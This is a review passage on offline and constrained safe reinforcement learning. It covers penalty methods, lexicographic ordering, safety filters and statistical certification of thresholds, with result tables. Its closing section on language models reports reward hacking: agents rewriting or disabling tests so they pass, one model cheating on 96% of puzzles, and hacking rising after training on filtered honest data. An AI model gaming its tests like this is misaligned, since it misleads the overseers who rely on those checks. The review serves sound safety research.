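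This avoids a separate procedure for estimating the new policy's total cost, which is often unstable. It still needs a value estimate, so errors in the data or the value function can make its results wrong.

The method's result is provably close to the best constrained one. Apart from the offline algorithm's own error, the gap is of the order of √(K/T) + 1/K, where K is the number of prices and T the number of rounds. More prices make the list finer but take longer to compare. The proof covers the average of the policies from all rounds, but the tested version keeps only the last policy to save memory. In the worked example, the last one could be (8, 35).

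In the experiments, O3SRL was the only method within the limit on all eight tasks. The rewards below are averages of the task-by-task results.

| Method | Tasks within a limit of 5 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| O3SRL | 8 of 8 | 0.51 |
| CAPS | 6 of 8 | 0.43 |
| FISOR | 6 of 8 | 0.37 |
| CDT | 2 of 8 | 0.61 |
| BC-Safe | 1 of 8 | 0.46 |
| BEAR-Lag | 1 of 8 | 0.46 |

BC-Safe did much worse here than at the benchmark's usual limits, where it was safe on six of these tasks. A limit of 5 leaves fewer trajectories to copy and little room for copying errors. A method that penalizes unsafe behavior can still learn from the other trajectories, which may explain much of O3SRL's advantage at strict limits.

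O3SRL's average cost was only about 16% of the limit, so it probably gave up some reward that the limit allowed. Its results also varied between runs. On DroneRun, the cost averaged 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three seeds. Costs can't be negative, so one run must have had about twice the allowed cost and the other two almost none.

On seven SafetyGymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, O3SRL was safe on six and CAPS on five. O3SRL was overly conservative on the Ant velocity task, where it earned a reward of 0.45, while FISOR earned 0.89 with zero cost.

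### What a fixed price misses

The researchers also trained policies on DroneCircle with each of the five penalty weights held fixed. With a limit of 40, the middle weight gave a reward of 0.82 at 1.88 times the limit, and the next higher weight gave 0.52 at 0.08 times the limit. None of the five gave a result in between. O3SRL, which kept changing the weight, earned 0.65 at 0.85 times the limit. With a limit of 5, O3SRL earned only slightly more than the best safe fixed weight, 0.49 compared with 0.47.

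The designer still has to choose the maximum penalty per unit of cost. With a maximum of 2 instead of 5, O3SRL exceeded the cost limit on five of the eight tasks, and its cost on DroneCircle was 13.32 times the limit. With a maximum of 10, it stayed within the limit on all eight tasks, but its reward on DroneCircle fell from 0.49 to 0.37. A low maximum fails in the five-trajectory example because, if the penalty could never exceed 0.1, the learner would never choose anything safer than (8, 35), however long it trained.

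### Putting safety strictly first

When a policy is scored by its reward minus a weighted cost, enough extra reward can always justify extra cost. At a weight of 0.1, a gain of 3 in return outweighs a rise of 20 in cost, which subtracts only 2 from the score. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this trade-off with a lexicographic order, in which reducing cost takes priority over increasing reward. The method first searches for a policy with the lowest possible cost, then for the highest-reward policy among those whose cost is at most κ. Both stages keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

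As defined, the second stage is the same constrained problem as in the first section. With perfect optimization, its solution for the five trajectories would again be the mixture with a return of about 6.2. Putting safety first therefore changes the route that training takes, but it needn't reduce reward any more than a penalty does.

The working algorithm is also closer to a price than the definition suggests. It alternates between two kinds of update to one policy network. The first clones recorded actions with weights that favour a low future cost. The second uses the weight

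exp(β A − λA_C)

where A and A_C are the reward and cost advantages from the section on gradual weights, and β sets how strongly reward counts. The multiplier λ follows the update rule given above. Without this penalty, the reward updates could undo what the policy had learned about safety. The first kind of update continues even when the policy is well within the limit, so its effect resembles a price that can't fall all the way to 0.

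Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the policy's cost from a random batch of the recorded data. If that means averaging the recorded costs, the estimate describes the policies that produced the data rather than the new policy, so the penalty on cost could keep rising after the new policy had become safe. Their version for several costs avoids this problem by using learned cost values, but it depends on the accuracy of those values.

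LexiSafe was tested on five velocity tasks and seven BulletSafetyGym tasks. It met the safety limit on all 12, compared with 9 for BC-Safe, and earned a higher average reward in both groups (0.79 against 0.70, and 0.61 against 0.55). LSPC-O, which trains separate models for safety and reward, also met the limit on all 12, with average rewards of 0.77 and 0.54, so LexiSafe's advantage over it is modest. The tests left out the navigation tasks with random layouts, where many other methods have trouble.

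The ordering makes the most difference when there are several kinds of cost. On a driving task, Yang and colleagues ranked crashes above speeding and both above reward, then repeated the test with speeding first. In each case, training brought the more important cost under its limit, then the other, and then raised the reward. For comparison, they subtracted a weighted sum of the two costs from the reward. They set the weight on speeding to 1 and tried weights from 10 to 5,000 on crashes, but none gave a satisfactory policy. Each weight stayed constant during training, so the test doesn't show whether adjusting both weights along the way would have worked as well as the ordering.

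The theory gives limited assurance about the final policy. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's cost after the safety stage exceeds κ by at most an amount that shrinks with the square root of the dataset's size, so quadrupling the data halves that amount. This bound applies before reward training starts, while their bound on lost reward applies after reward training. They acknowledge that such bounds may be loose for deep networks.

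### Replacing dangerous actions

A penalty or an ordering still lets an online agent collect unsafe experience while it learns. A safety filter prevents this by checking each action the policy proposes and replacing dangerous ones before the agent carries them out. Unlike the data filters in earlier sections, it acts in the environment.

In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) raise the usual objection that if a filter always steps in, the policy never experiences the results of the dangerous actions it proposes and may not learn to avoid them.

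Suppose a car comes up behind a slower one. Squeezing past would earn a reward of 8 but could cause a crash, staying behind earns 5, and braking hard earns 2. If the filter replaces every attempt to squeeze past with staying behind, proposing either action earns 5. Training then doesn't favor the safe one, and the policy may try to squeeze past if the designer later removes the filter.

Sun and colleagues' filter needs a model that predicts the next state. They assume an accurate simulator is available during training but requires too much computation to run once the robot is in use, so they want a policy that stays safe without the filter.

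Their method, S-3PO, keeps the filter on during training but gives the policy an "imaginary cost" for each dangerous proposal:

Δφ = φ(f(s, a)) − φ(f(s, a*))

Here φ is a score that rises with danger, f predicts the next state, a is the proposed action and a* is the filter's replacement. If the proposal would lead to a danger score of 0.5 and the replacement leads to −0.1, the imaginary cost is 0.6. The policy learns how dangerous its proposal was without the robot carrying it out. S-3PO trains the policy to bring the average of each episode's highest imaginary cost down to 0.

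Penalizing the size of the correction would be simpler, but a tiny change in steering can prevent a serious collision, and a large one can make little difference to safety. In a test with four hazards, the imaginary cost led to fewer violations than this simpler penalty.

### What happens when the filter comes off?

Sun and colleagues tested four kinds of simulated robot on nine navigation tasks, with two random seeds each. They compared S-3PO with TRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained with and without the same filter. The table shows their results averaged over the nine tasks.

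| Policy | Filter during the test | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, trained without the filter | Off | 2.61 | 0.68 |
| TRPO, trained with the filter | On | 2.59 | 0.08 |
| TRPO, trained with the filter | Off | 2.59 | 0.22 |
| S-3PO | Off | 2.39 | 0.06 |

The averages are rough because the tasks measure cost in two ways, and just over half of the first row's cost comes from one task with eight pillars. They still partly support the objection. Removing the filter nearly tripled the cost for policies trained with plain TRPO. But these policies had clearly learned something about safety, because even without the filter, they had a lower cost on seven of the nine tasks than policies that had never trained with one. Perhaps the replacement actions often slowed the robot down, which would make dangerous proposals less rewarding.

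Keeping the filter on barely reduced the reward, but making the policy safe without the filter reduced it more. S-3PO, which was trained to do this, earned about 8% less than the filtered TRPO policy. On the task with eight pillars, it earned 22% less, but its cost without the filter was 0.01 instead of 0.69. Some of this loss may come from the training method, which prioritizes safety in early updates and reward in later ones.

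S-3PO wasn't always safer. With eight hazards on the ground, its cost without the filter was 0.17, compared with 0.09 for the filtered TRPO policy. The claim of zero violations during training also fails for Walker, a two-legged robot whose cost was 0.27 at the end of training with the filter still on. The filter's guarantee assumes that the robot can always produce the acceleration or turn it needs, and a two-legged robot may not be able to.

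### A proof that filtering loses no reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can learn under a safety filter and eventually earn as much as the best safe policy. Its definition of safety is stricter than a limit on average cost. Some states count as failures, and the probability of ever entering one must be 0.

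The proof starts from the largest set of states in which some policy can stay safe forever. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop is outside this set, even though it hasn't crashed yet. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is inside the set. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

With such a filter, the actions that the agent can actually carry out are exactly the safe ones. For any measure Q of an action's long-term value,

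max over all proposals a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe actions a of Q(s, a)

where φ(s, a) now stands for the action that the filter lets through. The best value with the filter is therefore the same as the best value of any policy that never fails. If training gets within some amount ε of the first, the policy and filter together are within ε of the second.

In the driving example, the best safe choice is to stay behind, which earns 5. If the filter replaces squeezing past with braking, the policy learns to propose staying behind. If the filter replaces it with staying behind, the policy may propose either action, but the car stays behind in both cases. The proof holds even if the policy keeps proposing dangerous actions, as long as the filter keeps replacing them.

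The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every training episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists, and the designer uses the same one in training and deployment.
- The learning algorithm would converge on an ordinary problem of this kind.

The comparison is also with a policy that never fails, and the best policy under a limit on average cost may earn much more. If any cost counted as a failure in the five-trajectory example, only (2, 0) would be acceptable. A perfect filter would still achieve that return of 2, but a designer who could accept an average cost of 20 would be giving up a return of about 4.

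### Testing two imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in SafetyGymnasium. In one task the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a wall, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a wall. Both their filters use a fallback policy that another learning algorithm trained to keep the car safe.

The first filter uses a learned safety score and switches to the fallback policy when the score is too low. The second simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car stops safely. Stopping is always safe in these tasks, so a successful simulation proves that the car can still reach safety after the action.

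The simulation-based filter had no violations in either task over five random seeds. The score-based filter had some, but fewer than the two comparison methods, CPO and SAC. CPO is a constrained algorithm, and SAC is a standard one that learned without a filter but whose episodes ended at the first violation.

Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those from both comparison methods. In the circling task, the simulation-based filter led to faster learning and a clearly higher final return than SAC alone. The theorem doesn't imply such a gain, because a filter can't raise the best return available. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter speeds up learning by preventing unproductive exploration near the wall. Ending SAC's episodes at a violation also discouraged unsafe driving, so the filters weren't compared with an agent that was free to drive unsafely.

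The comparison leaves out the training of the fallback policy, which took two million simulated steps, while each driving task took 100,000 to 150,000. The count of zero violations starts only after that training. An algorithm that learns by trial and error where danger begins will usually need some unsafe experience, so a learned filter may just move the violations to an earlier stage. That is acceptable in a simulator, and one filter can then serve many tasks in the same environment. On a real road, the designer would need a safe way to obtain the filter.

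### Where the two sides differ

The proof and the objection are compatible because they concern different uses of the policy. Oh and colleagues keep the filter on after training, so it doesn't matter what the policy would do alone, whereas Sun and colleagues remove it, so the policy must avoid danger without it. Their results support both positions, since the filter barely reduced reward while it was on, and removing it made the ordinary policy less safe.

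Whether the filter can stay on depends partly on practical limits. The simulation-based filter, the only one with no violations in Oh and colleagues' tests, has to simulate up to 100 steps ahead before each action. That requires the kind of model that Sun and colleagues assume will be unavailable. The score-based filter runs without a simulator, but its errors let some violations through.

The second difference is how much the filter permits. A perfect filter blocks only actions that could make a failure unavoidable. If an overly cautious filter also blocked staying behind the slower car, the best remaining reward would fall from 5 to 2, and training could not recover the difference. If the filter is too permissive, the reward may stay high, but the agent can fail.

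The designer of a learned filter has to choose between these errors by setting the score at which the filter steps in. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept those with the highest return and fewest violations, which were 0.4 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for circling. They could do this because violations in the simulator did no harm.

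## How should a threshold be set, and can it be certified?

Many of the thresholds in the previous sections, including TraC's percentiles, came from trial and error in a simulator. A designer who has to test on a real road needs to decide in advance what counts as passing and how much testing is enough.

### A procedure for choosing

A practical procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the cost limit κ according to how much harm the application can tolerate.
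2. List the candidate filter thresholds.
3. Train a policy at each threshold.
4. Estimate each policy's return and cost from evidence that training didn't use.
5. Reject every policy without good evidence that its cost is within κ, and keep the one with the highest return among the rest. If none passes, deploy none of them.

The limit κ has to come from outside the data. If a delivery company set κ at its drivers' average cost, hiring more reckless drivers would loosen the limit. The list of thresholds to try should include values on both sides of κ. A threshold below κ leaves a margin for copying errors, and one above κ may still satisfy the limit on average, as the cut at 35 did in the five-trajectory example.

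The CDT paper (Liu et al.) ranks policies by safety first and reward second, as in step 5. It also uses behavior cloning on five selections of data across five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 10, which serves as a small trial of the procedure. The table shows normalized reward and cost for three of the selections. "Near the limit" means trajectories with costs slightly above or below 10.

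| Task | BC-Safe | Near the limit | BC-All | Best that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 1.04 | 0.91 / 1.45 | BC-Safe |
| CarCircle | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.62 | Near the limit |
| CarRun | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.01 | Near the limit |
| DroneCircle | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.24 | 0.73 / 2.81 | Near the limit |
| DroneRun | 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.63 / 3.57 | 0.50 / 0.28 | BC-All |

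The other two selections, high-cost trajectories and those with the highest return at each cost, produced unsafe policies on all five tasks. Only BC-Safe produced safe policies on all five, with an average reward of 0.71. Choosing the safe selection with the highest reward for each task raises that average to 0.76.

One could not have predicted these choices from the cost of the training data. On DroneRun, a policy cloned from trajectories with costs near the limit had a cost of 3.57 times the limit, while a policy cloned from all trajectories, including some with much higher costs, had a cost of 0.28 times the limit.

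Even a threshold derived from theory may need testing. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) built a filter that replaces a robot's dangerous actions while the robot is running. In theory, the filter should activate when a learned safety value falls to 0, but they raise that threshold in practice because the learned values are inexact.

### Why old data is poor evidence about cost

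One way to carry out step 4 offline, without running the policies, is to reweight the recorded trajectories so that those the new policy would produce more often than the old one count for more. To compute a trajectory's weight, the designer divides the new policy's probability of each recorded action by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios together.

These products quickly become extreme. Suppose the recorded driver braked or held speed with equal probability at each of 200 steps, and the new policy brakes 60% of the time. Each recorded braking action multiplies the drive's weight by 1.2, and each decision to hold speed multiplies it by 0.8. Most drives end up with a weight near 0, and a few have very large ones. By the usual measure, 10,000 recorded drives have an effective sample size of about 4. The designer also often doesn't know the old policy's probabilities.

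The alternative is a learned cost function, which has to extrapolate to actions that don't appear in the data. Liu and colleagues give an example with three actions whose rewards are 1, 2 and 3 and whose costs are 0, 0 and 10. The data contain only the first two. A model that continues the pattern will predict that the third action has the highest reward and a cost of 0. A policy that always takes the action predicted to be best then incurs a cost of 10 every time.

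Biased cost estimates can lead to a bad choice of threshold, just as they can cause errors in the Lagrangian method. If the estimates understate every candidate's cost by 5, a policy with a true cost of 24 appears to meet a limit of 20. Overstating every candidate's return by 5 wouldn't change how the candidates rank by return.

### Lucky trajectories

The recorded costs can be misleading even when they are all correct. In the earlier driving example, a cost filter keeps reckless drives that happened to meet no traffic. Requiring a high return as well can make the problem worse, because it favours those drives over careful ones.

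Suppose a dataset holds 100 careful drives and 100 hurried ones, and the cost limit is 20. Every careful drive has a return of 6 and a cost of 10. Every hurried drive has a return of 10, but its cost depends on traffic that the driver can't see in advance. Twenty of the hurried drives were on an empty road and had a cost of 0, while the other 80 had a cost of 50 each, so the average cost of a hurried drive is 40.

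| Filter | Drives kept | Average cost of the kept data | Average cost of the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ≤ 20 | 100 careful, 20 hurried | 8.3 | 15 |
| C ≤ 20 and R ≥ 8 | 20 hurried | 0 | 40 |

The plain cost filter does little harm here. One-sixth of the drives it keeps are hurried, so the clone has a higher cost than its training data but stays within the limit. Adding a minimum return removes all the careful drives. The remaining data have the highest return and no cost, but a clone trained on them will hurry every time, and its cost will be twice the limit.

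If the driver could see the traffic before choosing a speed, the clone could learn to hurry only on empty roads, and the 20 drives would be good examples. When the traffic is hidden, the evidence against hurrying is in the 80 drives that the filter deleted. A designer can use that evidence by estimating the cost of each way of driving from all the drives that used it, before choosing which drives to copy.

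### Outlier tests

CDT trains on relabelled copies of trajectories, so one lucky trajectory could become the example it imitates for many different requests. Liu and colleagues tested how lucky trajectories affect CDT by changing the recorded cost of between 0.1% and 2% of the high-cost trajectories in the DroneRun data to a value below the limit.

One attempted remedy spreads the copies over several trajectories near the best safe one, with closer trajectories more likely to be copied. The other is a density filter, which divides the cost-reward plot into a grid and deletes trajectories in nearly empty cells.

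| Share of false outliers | Spreading the copies, reward / cost | Density filter, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.70 |
| 0.4% | 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.63 / 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.68 / 0.31 | 0.61 / 0.99 |
| 1.5% | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.75 |
| 2% | 0.59 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 1.32 |

On the clean data, CDT had a reward of 0.64 and a cost of 0.58. The policy stayed safe throughout when the copies were spread, but it exceeded the limit at 2% outliers with the density filter. The costs don't rise steadily with the share of outliers, which suggests much of the variation comes from the three random seeds. Liu and colleagues don't report CDT's results without either remedy, so the test shows that CDT tolerated a few outliers but not how much either remedy helped.

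The density filter relies on lucky trajectories being rare. It would keep the 20 lucky drives in the example above because they make up a tenth of the data. It also deleted some genuine trajectories in sparse parts of the DroneRun plot. For very random environments, Liu and colleagues suggest training a model of how likely each state is to follow from the last, then deleting the trajectories with the least likely sequences of events. They have not tested this.

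In the DSRL paper, Liu and colleagues ran a harsher test on several algorithms by relabelling up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories, lowering their recorded cost and raising their return. Several did much worse. In SafetyGymnasium, the reward of CPQ, a method that relies on learned value estimates, fell sharply and its cost rose.

### How many test episodes are enough?

Running the policy avoids most of these problems, because the test episodes include bad luck as often as deployment would, provided the conditions are the same. But a small test can also be lucky. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far an average can mislead. If n independent episodes have an average cost of c̄, and no episode can cost more than B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

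true average cost ≤ c̄ + B √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the risk of error that the designer accepts. The policy passes if the right-hand side is at most κ, which requires

n ≥ B² ln(1/δ) / (2(κ − c̄)²)

The table below shows how many episodes the designer needs in the five-trajectory example, where costs run from 0 to 60, with κ = 20 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). It assumes that each policy's test average equals the average cost of its training data. The last column is for a designer who tests ten thresholds.

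| Filter | Observed average cost | Episodes, one threshold | Episodes per policy, ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ≤ 20 (BC-Safe) | 8.67 (exactly 26/3) | 42 | 75 |
| C ≤ 35 | 15.25 | 239 | 423 |
| C ≤ 20 and R ≥ 6 | 18 | 1,349 | 2,385 |

Looser thresholds take more testing to certify because they leave a smaller gap between the observed cost and the limit. The number of tests required grows with the inverse square of that gap, so halving the gap requires four times as many. The filters that earn more reward by using up the cost allowance therefore need the most testing.

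The last column is higher because testing more policies makes it more likely that one over the limit passes by luck. If ten policies are all slightly over the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 50%. Dividing δ by ten caps that chance at 5%. The designer can often save episodes by choosing one policy with a small first test, then testing only that policy on fresh episodes. The 239-episode requirement then applies because the final test has only one candidate.

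Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible cost, so it can require far more episodes than are necessary to certify a policy. If a 1,000-step episode could have a cost of up to 1,000, certifying a policy with an observed average cost of 15.25 would take more than 66,000 episodes. Bounds that also use the variation in the observed costs need fewer episodes when most costs are similar.

DSRL usually evaluates each trained policy on 20 episodes, which is far too few for this kind of proof. If episode costs range from 0 to 60 and the limit is 20, a policy would need an observed average cost below 3.6 to pass at 95% confidence. The published scores are useful for comparing methods, but one policy's score is weak evidence that it meets the limit.

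### Certifying the selected data

*Certified Safety Curation* reduces the need for testing by checking the training data instead of the policy. A person, or a program standing in for one, answers two kinds of question:

- Which of these two short clips looks safer?
- Did this whole episode exceed its cost limit?

A network trained on the answers to the first question gives each state a safety value, and a trajectory's score is the average value of its states. To set the threshold, the designer draws 200 trajectories at random from the dataset and gets a yes or no answer to the second question for each. This procedure doesn't require anyone to record a cost for every step.

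The method then tests a fixed list of thresholds, from the strictest, which keeps the 15% of trajectories with the highest scores, to the loosest, which keeps 70%. Let α be the largest acceptable share of unsafe trajectories in the selection, where unsafe means over the cost limit. The experiments mainly use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. At each threshold, the method does the following:

1. Count how many of the 200 labelled trajectories are in the selection, and how many of those are unsafe.
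2. Calculate the probability of seeing so few unsafe ones if the selection's true unsafe share were just over α.
3. If that probability is at most δ, accept the threshold and move to the next looser one. Otherwise stop.

The method returns the last threshold it accepted. If the strictest threshold fails, it refuses to certify anything.

At the strictest threshold, about 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories are in the selection. If a quarter of the selection were unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe trajectories about 10% of the time. The threshold therefore passes only if the sample contains no more than four. This means the unsafe share of the sample has to be well below the 25% target, just as a policy's observed cost has to be well below κ.

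This method tests twelve thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't need to divide δ by twelve. It can return a bad threshold only if it wrongly accepts the first bad one in the list, and the chance of that is at most δ. Dividing δ instead produced far fewer certificates. On PointGoal1, the share of random label samples that led to one fell from 65% to about 30%.

### What the guarantee promises

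Proposition 1 in the paper states that

Pr[the method certifies a threshold, and more than a share α of the selected trajectories are unsafe] ≤ δ

The probability is over the random choice of the 200 trajectories. The guarantee requires correct labels, a random sample, and scores and thresholds that the designer fixed before drawing the sample. It is called distribution-free because it assumes nothing about how returns and costs are distributed. It also holds when the safety scores are poor, since poor scores mostly lead to refusals.

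The guarantee limits how often the method issues a false certificate across all attempts, which does not mean that 90% of the certificates it issues are correct. On a difficult dataset, it may issue very few certificates, all of them wrong. The researchers measured this by repeating the labelling thousands of times. On the Ant velocity task, fewer than 1% of the samples led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. On PointGoal1, 65% of the samples led to a certificate, and only about 7% of those certificates were false.

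The share of certificates that are false is at most δ divided by the probability of getting a certificate. With δ = 0.1, this limit is about 15% when the probability is 65%, but 83% when the probability is 12%, which is almost no protection. A designer can estimate the probability from the labels already collected, although the estimate tends to be too high when certificates are rare.

### Results and the cost of labels

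The rate of false certification never exceeded 7.8%, compared with the permitted 10%, across 14 tasks and several sample sizes, with 2,000 random samples for each setting. The guarantee therefore held in practice, but with α = 0.25 the method certified a selection on only four of the 15 main tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1), and with α = 0.1 it almost never certified one.

The main obstacle was the gap between α and the unsafe share of the best available selection. The table shows how many labels each task needed for a 50% chance of a certificate.

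| Task | Gap below α = 0.25 | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.127 | 140 |
| Walker2d | 0.110 | 203 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.061 | 501 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.037 | 1,064 |
| Swimmer | 0.014 | More than 3,200 |

Halving the gap roughly triples the number of labels needed. If even the best selection is more than 25% unsafe, more labels won't help, and refusal is the correct result.

When the method does not issue a certificate, it still returns a cautious selection, marked as uncertified. Policies cloned from its selections met the cost limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, the same number as BC-Safe, which needs a label for every trajectory. Only four of those 12 selections were certified.

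The comparisons between clips contributed less than the design suggests. A classifier trained only on the 200 yes-or-no labels met the limit on 11 tasks. Using the comparisons for scoring does leave all 200 labels available for the check. Both kinds of label came from the benchmark's cost function, so the experiments don't show how accurately people would answer either question.

The same settings also produced safe policies on five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 10. On DroneRun, however, the average return was 42, compared with 383 for a policy cloned from all the data and 160 for BC-Safe. The method cannot detect when a selection is too conservative to be useful, so the designer must still measure reward.

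### Does it cover the data or the policy?

The guarantee covers only the selected data, and it limits the share of unsafe trajectories, not the average cost of the selection. If 25% of the selected trajectories cost 100 each and the rest cost 10, the selection meets α = 0.25, but its average cost is 32.5, above the limit of 25 used for the navigation tasks. *Certified Safety Curation* also tested a version that certifies the average cost of the data. With 200 labels, that version issued certificates on only one task, PointGoal1, and for at most 8% of the samples.

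A certificate for the data doesn't certify a policy trained on it, because the learned policy adds its own errors. The stricter cut on Swimmer described earlier led to a cost of 59, even though the selection, which was uncertified, was only 14.5% unsafe, well within the 25% target. On Walker2d, the selection was certified, and ordinary behavior cloning on it produced a safe policy. But a policy trained on the same selection with CPL, a method that learns from preferences between clips, had an average cost of 51, against a limit of 20.

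Cleaner data tends to lower a policy's cost. The researchers compared 235 selections with the policies cloned from them and found that, within tasks, the unsafe share explained about 41% of the variation in the policy's cost. They also trained CDT on certified selections from four tasks, and all 36 runs were safe. Its cost fell from 37 to 7 on CarGoal1, where the limit was 25, and from 37 to 5 on PointGoal1, but it lost about three-quarters of its return on both tasks.

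To certify a policy, the designer has to run it. The researchers did this and used a bound that accounts for the variation in observed costs. The bound certified that the average cost was within the limit for every random seed on 10 of the 15 tasks, while the measured average was within the limit on 12. The certificate applies only to the tested policy under the test conditions, so a policy retrained on the same data needs a new test.

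## Does filtering experience make language models safe?

A language model writes one token at a time, so each token is an action and the text so far is the state. A trajectory is a whole response, or a whole run when the model works as an agent that runs commands and uses tools. The reward comes from a grader, such as a set of software tests or a second model trained on people's preferences. The cost measures harm or rule-breaking.

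A tempting response earns a high score by cheating the grader or breaking a rule. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might rewrite the tests so they always pass, which researchers call reward hacking. A conservative response refuses the task or does little of it.

Costs are harder to record for language models than in a simulator. SafetyGymnasium records every violation exactly, but software tests can't detect a cheat that passes them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies training in which an automatic check supplies the reward. It shows that if this check is the only evidence of correctness, even a complete record of training, with every response, score and gradient, doesn't help a monitor tell cheats from correct answers. A designer who wants to filter by cost therefore needs separate evidence, such as human review, stricter tests or a second model as a judge.

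### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and the designer trains it only on those that pass a filter. A filter with one threshold for reward and another for harm works like BC-Safe with a minimum return added. The table shows the results of applying such a filter to five invented responses to a request to fix a program.

| Response | Reward | Harm | Reward at least 7 | Reward at least 7, harm at most 0.2 |
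|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the tests so that they always pass | 10 | 0.9 | Kept | Dropped |
| Repairs the program but deletes a user's files | 9 | 0.7 | Kept | Dropped |
| Repairs the program | 9 | 0.1 | Kept | Kept |
| Repairs half of the faults | 5 | 0.1 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | Dropped | Dropped |

A common variant keeps only the highest-scoring of n responses. If 1% of responses cheat and every cheat outscores every honest answer, the chance of keeping a cheat is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% when n is 10 and 63% when n is 100.

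*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with reward models trained to imitate a known true reward. As n grew, the true reward of the chosen response sometimes rose and then fell, and mistakes in the training labels made this worse. With a softer rule that doesn't always choose the top-scoring response, the true reward reached the same peak and then stayed nearly level when the rule's setting suited the task.

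*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter with no harm threshold. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the answer and one for the tests, and the model can edit both. The researchers can check the arithmetic directly, so they know exactly which solutions are cheats. They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of those, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

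A model that cloned this data perfectly would cheat about 1.2% of the time. But Khalifa and colleagues followed the cloning with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests, and several models began to cheat regularly within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles, although it didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning without the cloning stage. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated in either case.

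That comparison changes the whole cloning stage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cheats. A second experiment isolated it better by keeping the dataset at 2,000 examples and setting the share of cheats to 5%, 10% or 20%. Models trained on the higher shares started cheating earlier. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the tests, as some of the examples did, so it probably learned that method from them. A smaller model that discovered cheating by itself changed the puzzle's target number instead.

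### Separate models of reward and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained problem from the first section to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally trains one reward model on people's choices between two responses. Dai and colleagues collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments.

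For each pair, the cost model learns which response is more harmful and whether each one is safe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives its loss, where y₁ is the more harmful response, y₂ is the other, and s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one:

L = −E[ln σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂))] − E[ln σ(s₁c(y₁)) + ln σ(s₂c(y₂))]

The first term pushes the cost of y₁ above that of y₂. The second pushes the costs of unsafe responses above 0 and those of safe responses below 0. The language model then learns to maximize expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, and a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its starting behaviour.

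Safe responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. If nine responses have a cost of −2 each and a tenth has a cost of 15, the average is −0.3, which satisfies a limit of 0 despite one very harmful response. Rejection sampling with a harm threshold would drop that response from the training data, but it wouldn't guarantee that the trained model never writes a similar one.

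Later work has kept the two models and changed other parts of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to satisfy the constraint with high probability, much like the certificates in the previous section. It uses a cost model to measure harm, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the cost model fails to detect.

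### When every kept response is honest

Khalifa and colleagues' filter let some cheats through. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner asked whether removing every cheat would be enough in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each included an incorrect test case. The model could pass that test only by writing a special case for it, which the researchers counted as a hack.

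The experiment had three steps:

1. Generate responses with an instruction to pass the tests even if this requires special cases.
2. Remove the hacks.
3. Train the model on the remaining responses, with the instruction deleted from the prompts.

With the instruction, the model hacked 28% of the time. Azarbal and colleagues sampled ten responses to each problem so that they could usually find an honest one, then used another language model to check for hacks. They also searched the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that this second model had missed. The final dataset had only 146 examples.

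After this training, GPT-4o-mini hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained it on the same responses but left the instruction in the prompts, it hacked less often than before. The responses were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prompts.

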